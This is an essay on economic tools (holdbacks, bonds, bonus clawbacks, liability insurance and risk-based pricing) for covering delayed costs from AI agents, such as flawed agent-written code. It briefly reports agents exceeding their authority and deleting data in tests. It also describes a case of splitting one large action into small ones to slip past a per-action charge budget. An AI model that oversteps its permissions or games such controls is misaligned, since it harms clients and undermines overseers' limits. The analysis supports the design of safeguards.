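A valid claim is worth only what the responsible firm can still pay when the cost appears. Economists call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such a firm takes too little care, does too much risky business and has less reason to buy liability insurance, because others bear any loss beyond its assets. For example, a firm with $10,000 in assets has no more reason to prevent a $40,000 loss than a $10,000 one.

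Delay makes the problem worse. About half of new US businesses close within five years, so a client who discovers a fault in year six may find nobody to sue. Even if the firm survives, the manager who chose a cheap, unchecked agent may have collected a bonus for it and changed jobs.

Several instruments address this by securing the money, or a promise from someone who can pay, before anything goes wrong.

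| Instrument | Whose money is at stake | Use for AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback | The seller's | Possible in any contract, but apparently no standard form for agents |
| Bond | The bonding company's, then the deployer's | Proposed |
| Deferred pay and clawback | The decision-maker's | Common in banking, but no rules aimed at agents |
| Liability insurance | The insurer's | On sale, with limited cover |

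### How large a holdback has to be

A holdback is the part of a payment that the buyer withholds until a stated period has passed without a covered failure. Construction clients commonly withhold 5% to 10% of the price. Suppose a software firm sells an agent-written system for $100,000, and the client withholds $10,000 for a year. The system has a 30% chance of a failure that would cost the client $40,000. The firm could halve that chance by spending $5,000 to check the system.

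The check is worth buying, because it saves 15% × $40,000 = $6,000 on average. But the firm loses only the holdback if the system fails, so the check saves the firm just 15% × $10,000 = $1,500. It will skip the check unless the sum at stake, S, is large enough:

15% × S > $5,000, so S must be at least $33,334

That assumes every failure appears while the client still has the money. If half of failures appear later, the check lowers the firm's chance of losing the holdback by only 7.5 percentage points, and the required holdback rises to $66,667. This is more than the harm, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the client's loss.

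Holding the money longer reduces the sum needed. In the next table, half of all failures appear in the first year, half of the remainder in the second, and so on.

| Length of holdback | Share of failures it catches | Sum that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | $113,800 |
| 12 months | 50% | $66,667 |
| 24 months | 75% | $44,400 |
| 31 months | 83% | $40,000 |
| 48 months | 94% | $35,600 |

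A client that can't hold back more than its possible loss of $40,000 would therefore have to keep the money for about 31 months.

Tying up money also has a cost. If the firm borrows at 10% a year and the client earns 4% on the sum it keeps, a $40,000 holdback costs them together about $6,200 over 31 months, while the check produces a net benefit of only $1,000. If the client can verify the check, the contract should require it. A holdback makes more sense for larger risks and for care that the client can't observe.

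Both sides can game a holdback. The seller can cover a fault with a temporary fix until the holdback period ends, or blame the fault on the client's edits. The client can invent a defect to avoid the last payment. It can also go bankrupt while holding the money, as the British construction company Carillion did in 2018. Keeping the money in a neutral account protects it, and a contract that names the tests and an independent person to judge the results reduces disputes.

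A repair warranty sets no money aside, so it is worthless if the seller goes out of business. The seller also pays only for the repair, which may cost much less than the client loses in business. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) mention a few similar performance guarantees for AI systems but expect them to become a smaller part of the market.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a version for agents that trade with each other. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, would hold the payment and release it once the agent proved it had finished the task. Agents could also pledge their reputation scores as collateral. But payment on completion doesn't help with a fault that appears in month 14 unless the program holds the money that long, and an agent's lost reputation doesn't compensate the client.

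### Bonds for cleaning up afterwards

A 1977 US law requires coal companies to provide a bond before they mine. The bond is usually a promise by a specialist insurer, called a surety, to pay for restoring the land if the company doesn't. The surety can then seek repayment from the company, so the company still has a reason to do the work, and the surety has a reason to check the company's finances first.

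Regulators release the bond in stages. They can return up to 60% once the company has refilled and reshaped the land, and more once plants are growing. They keep the rest until at least five years after the last planting, or ten years in dry regions, because a hillside that looks stable in the first spring may not stay stable.

Bonds have been weakest when they had no outside guarantor. Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", meaning they promise to pay from their own funds. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding. A company can also underestimate the cost of restoration, or leave a mine idle to postpone the work.

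Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that properly backed bonds change behaviour. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made producers post bonds. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

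A similar bond could cover what an agent leaves behind that someone will have to remove, such as running services, access keys and temporary data formats. The deployer could get part of the bond back when all the old tests pass and the rest after two years. Ordinary upkeep is harder to bond, because four copies of an addition function may never cause any work, whereas an inspector can see a damaged hillside.

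### Taking back the decision-maker's pay

Holdbacks and bonds put the firm's money at risk, while deferral and clawback put at risk the pay of the person who made the decision. An employer can defer a bonus for years and cancel it if problems emerge, or claw back a bonus it has already paid. Since 2015, British rules have required banks to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. In the United States, the board of Wells Fargo cancelled or recovered about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission.

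Whether these rules make bankers more careful is less clear:

- Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested pay schemes on loan officers in India. Strong rewards for good loans led officers to examine applications more carefully and lend more profitably, but deferring the reward weakened this effect.
- In a laboratory experiment that the Bank of England published in 2018, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues found that the threat of losing a bonus could reduce risk-taking. The effect weakened when pay also depended on reaching a high target.
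- Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied US companies that had adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers manipulated the accounts less, but cut spending such as research more, which also raises this year's profit.
- Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, show in a theoretical model that moderate deferral can improve risk management in some conditions, while very strict deferral backfires.

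The third result is the most worrying for delayed costs, because the managers replaced a short-sighted act that the clawback covered with one that it didn't. If a firm ties a manager's bonus to repairs of agent-written code, the manager could similarly postpone repairs or class them as new features. British regulators also relaxed their rules in October 2025, shortening the required bonus deferral for senior bankers to four years.

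A firm can still use a modest version of these schemes without new law by recording who approved each agent and making part of that person's bonus depend on the upkeep two years later, with someone else measuring it.

### Which year's insurance policy pays

Liability insurance can pay a claim larger than the deployer's total assets. Whether it covers late costs depends largely on the type of policy. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim comes much later. A "claims-made" policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, usually only if the underlying work took place after a date stated in the policy.

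Suppose a firm delivers agent-written code in 2026, an error destroys a customer's files in 2028, and the customer claims in 2030.

| What happens to the firm | Occurrence cover | Claims-made cover |
|---|---|---|
| It renews the same cover every year | The 2028 policy pays | The 2030 policy pays |
| It closes in 2029 | The 2028 policy pays | Nothing, unless it bought extra time for reporting claims |
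| Its insurer excludes AI from 2029 | The 2028 policy pays | Nothing |
| It closes in 2027 | Normally nothing | Nothing, unless it bought extra time for reporting claims and the policy covers harm that happens after it closed |

Occurrence cover is better for the customer, but US firms usually have it only for injury and property damage. Professional and cyber policies, which cover more kinds of financial loss, are usually claims-made. Most of the late costs that researchers have measured for agents are financial, so cover for them depends on the firm continuing to renew its policy. A customer can reduce the risk of losing this cover by requiring the firm to buy several years of extra reporting time if it closes or changes insurer.

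### What insurers sell and exclude

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from older policies that don't mention AI. The industry calls this "silent" cover because the insurer has neither priced the risk nor excluded it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in a market for explicit cover.

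Insurers have begun to close the gap with exclusions. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a standard form dated January 2026, removes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from products and completed-operations cover, the part of a US policy that pays for harm from goods already sold and work already finished. The exclusion therefore applies to late harm. A broader form works with both occurrence and claims-made policies, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. This definition covers any agent built on a language model.

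The exclusions are optional, but a lawyer told Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers increasingly file with state regulators to use them. Regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Other insurers keep their policy wording but interpret it more narrowly, and the law firm Fenwick warns that customers may discover this only when they file a claim. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that cyber policies define an attacker, and that it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system fits the definition.

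A smaller group of insurers sells explicit cover. Cowbell's cyber policy for organisations with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion has limits of up to $10 million and includes AI-related incidents. In November 2026, Cowbell added a separate policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). That policy covers the business's own losses and other people's claims when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. Cowbell assesses applicants on how they monitor their AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern their use.

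One of Cowbell's examples is a delayed cost. A bookkeeping firm's agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients later face penalties and interest and sue the firm. Code that works but takes longer to change would probably not count as an incident, because unlike the tax loss, it has no clear error, claimant or amount. Cowbell sells both policies on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

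*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes how other insurers specialise. Munich Re emphasises models that perform worse than promised, Armilla covers false output and broader AI liability, and Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on intellectual property and technology errors. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC combines a safety standard, an audit and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is.

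Insurers quote a price for each applicant and publish few figures. Trout and colleagues call the new policies expensive, hard to get and often narrow. The highest coverage limits are about $50 million, and their report estimates that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times that amount.

### Setting a premium from the agent's record

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers shouldn't charge every user of the same model the same price, because a deleted file that costs nothing in a test environment could be very expensive at a bank. They propose setting a separate price for each combination of customer, task and trace (the record of an agent's actions in one run).

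A set of fixed rules first gives every action a score:

Action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of (reach, uncertainty, position in the run, attribution)

Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, reading a file scores zero. Attribution means how clearly the record ties a result to the agent. The run's score combines the average action with the worst ones, and a curve fitted to past cases converts it into a chance of a claim, p. The expected claim is then:

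L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here v is the average attribution, ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the first part of the loss, which the customer pays) and C is the policy limit. Suppose p is 2%, v is 0.9, ρ is 10%, S is $40,000, D is $5,000 and C is $30,000. The insurer would pay 0.9 × 0.9 × $30,000 = $24,300 on a claim, so L is 2% of that, or $486.

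The premium adds a margin θ and a charge for bad outcomes:

Premium = (1 + θ) × L + λ × expected shortfall at 95%

In the example, the expected shortfall is 2/5 × $24,300 = $9,720. With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the premium is about $3,500, and more than four-fifths of it pays for protection against bad outcomes.

Xu and colleagues tested trace-based pricing on 25,000 simulated runs. Its prices differed from the expected loss by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 when each product had a single price. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, and some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000.

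But the "true" losses in this test came from the researchers' own rules, because almost no real claims exist yet. The $569 is evidence that the price follows those rules closely, but not that it predicts what insurers will pay. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sample labels, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

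Accurate prices didn't reduce the losses, either. Losses fell only when the system used the score to send risky actions for review before they happened. On 1,000 real coding traces, this review cut the expected shortfall by 72%. It gave the same protection as a panel of AI reviewers while reviewing 19% of runs instead of 51%.

The method's main weakness for delayed costs is that the trace ends when the run does. In the trace, writing four copies of a function looks like any other edit. The method could account for delayed costs only if someone linked old traces to later repairs and used those records to set the rules. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, since an insurer can't compare the histories of agents that do anything they are asked.

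### Charging for each action

A second proposal, in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), is to set a price before every action that affects the outside world. The charge is based on a comparison between the action and a safe default that the contract fixes in advance. The default might be saving a draft instead of sending an email, or recording a proposed table deletion instead of carrying it out.

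Charge = risk(loss if the agent acts) − risk(loss if it takes the safe default)

The risk measure gives extra weight to large losses:

risk(L) = (1/η) × ln(average of e^(η × L))

Suppose deleting a table has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and recording the proposal carries no risk of loss. Deleting the table therefore has an average loss of $100. With η = 0.0002, the charge for deleting it is about $310, and a more cautious insurer would set η higher.

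The agent starts with a budget. A separate program lets it act only if a cautious estimate of the action's charge fits within the remaining budget, then deducts that estimate. Otherwise the agent takes the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if the estimates are high enough with 95% probability, the true charges add up to no more than the budget with at least 95% probability.

An agent could try to avoid charges by splitting a large action into small ones. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) addresses this by basing the charge on the running total. In one test, the charge was 1.5 times the amount by which total refunds exceeded $50, so a $500 refund used 675 units of budget. Ten $50 coupons also used 675 units: 0 for the first and 75 for each of the other nine. When the program calculated the charge for each coupon separately, all ten went through without a charge. The protection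 works only within one account or contract, so a firm could still split an action between two companies it controls.

Chen's second paper tests the system on databases, refunds, shopping and air travel. In 30 live database runs with three models and a small budget, the system prevented all the losses that occurred without it, but the budget was too small to allow the harmful action at all, so a simple ban would have had the same effect. The budget limits how much an agent may do but doesn't make a permitted action safer. In 360 replayed database runs, no agent carried out a destructive action with a budget of 6,250 units, but 53.3% did with 6,500, and average losses returned to roughly their uninsured level.

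The formula counts losses only up to a fixed end time, T. If T is the end of the run, later losses add nothing to the charge. A training reward has the same gap. A contract could set T two years after the run ends, but someone would then have to predict two years of consequences before each action.

### Problems that a better formula won't solve

Insurers normally set prices using past claims, but public records of AI incidents rarely include the cost. Trout and colleagues also expect claims data to go out of date quickly because agents change fast. They would base prices on regular tests of each agent instead. That can work for misdirected payments, but a one-day test reveals little about a loss that takes two years to appear.

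Three providers supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, so a single fault could cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose claims average $500 per customer in a normal year, but a shared model fault, with a 1% chance each year, would raise them to $20,000. An insurer with 1,000 customers would pay $695,000 a year on average, but $20 million in a year with the fault. Adding customers raises both figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't spread the risk. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, adding a heavy charge for bad outcomes raised the share of cases in which premiums covered the claims from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

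Trout and colleagues suggest excluding failures of the underlying model from insurance coverage for now. The deployer then bears that loss and can recover little of it from a provider whose contract caps liability. Without good logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's settings caused the failure.

**Less care after buying cover.** Suppose the software firm from the holdback example insures its $40,000 risk with a $10,000 deductible. Running the $5,000 check now saves it only $1,500, as with the small holdback, unless the premium also falls. Assume the premium equals expected claims, which are 30% × $30,000 = $9,000. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, or $2,250 here. The check would then save the firm $3,750 in total, which is less than it costs, so the firm would still skip it. If the insurer passed on the full $4,500 reduction in expected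 claims, the check would save $6,000 and the firm would run it, but the insurer has to be able to verify that it did.

Insurers can also make their customers more careful. US property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for cover. An insurer has less reason to help prevent costs that arise after a one-year claims-made policy ends, because the customer may have moved to a competitor by then.

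**Small firms.** A two-person consultancy may not survive having $40,000 tied up for 31 months, which a large provider can easily manage. In Texas, many of the small producers that left had poor records, which suggests that the bond removed some firms that had relied on never paying for damage. But a careful new firm has no record to show a surety, so it may pay as much for a bond as a careless one. Releasing a holdback in stages, or letting small firms share a bond, would make these requirements easier for them to meet.

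Insurance and bonds normally pay when someone shows a loss and its cause. A patient can't show that her doctor missed a growth because of an AI tool, and a volunteer maintainer has no claim for her extra evenings of work. A payment in advance avoids the need for a claim. For example, an open-source project could ask for a deposit with each large agent-written patch and spend it on maintenance if the patch needs repairs within a year. Somebody would still have to set the amount, and the deposit would turn away careful contributors who can't afford it.
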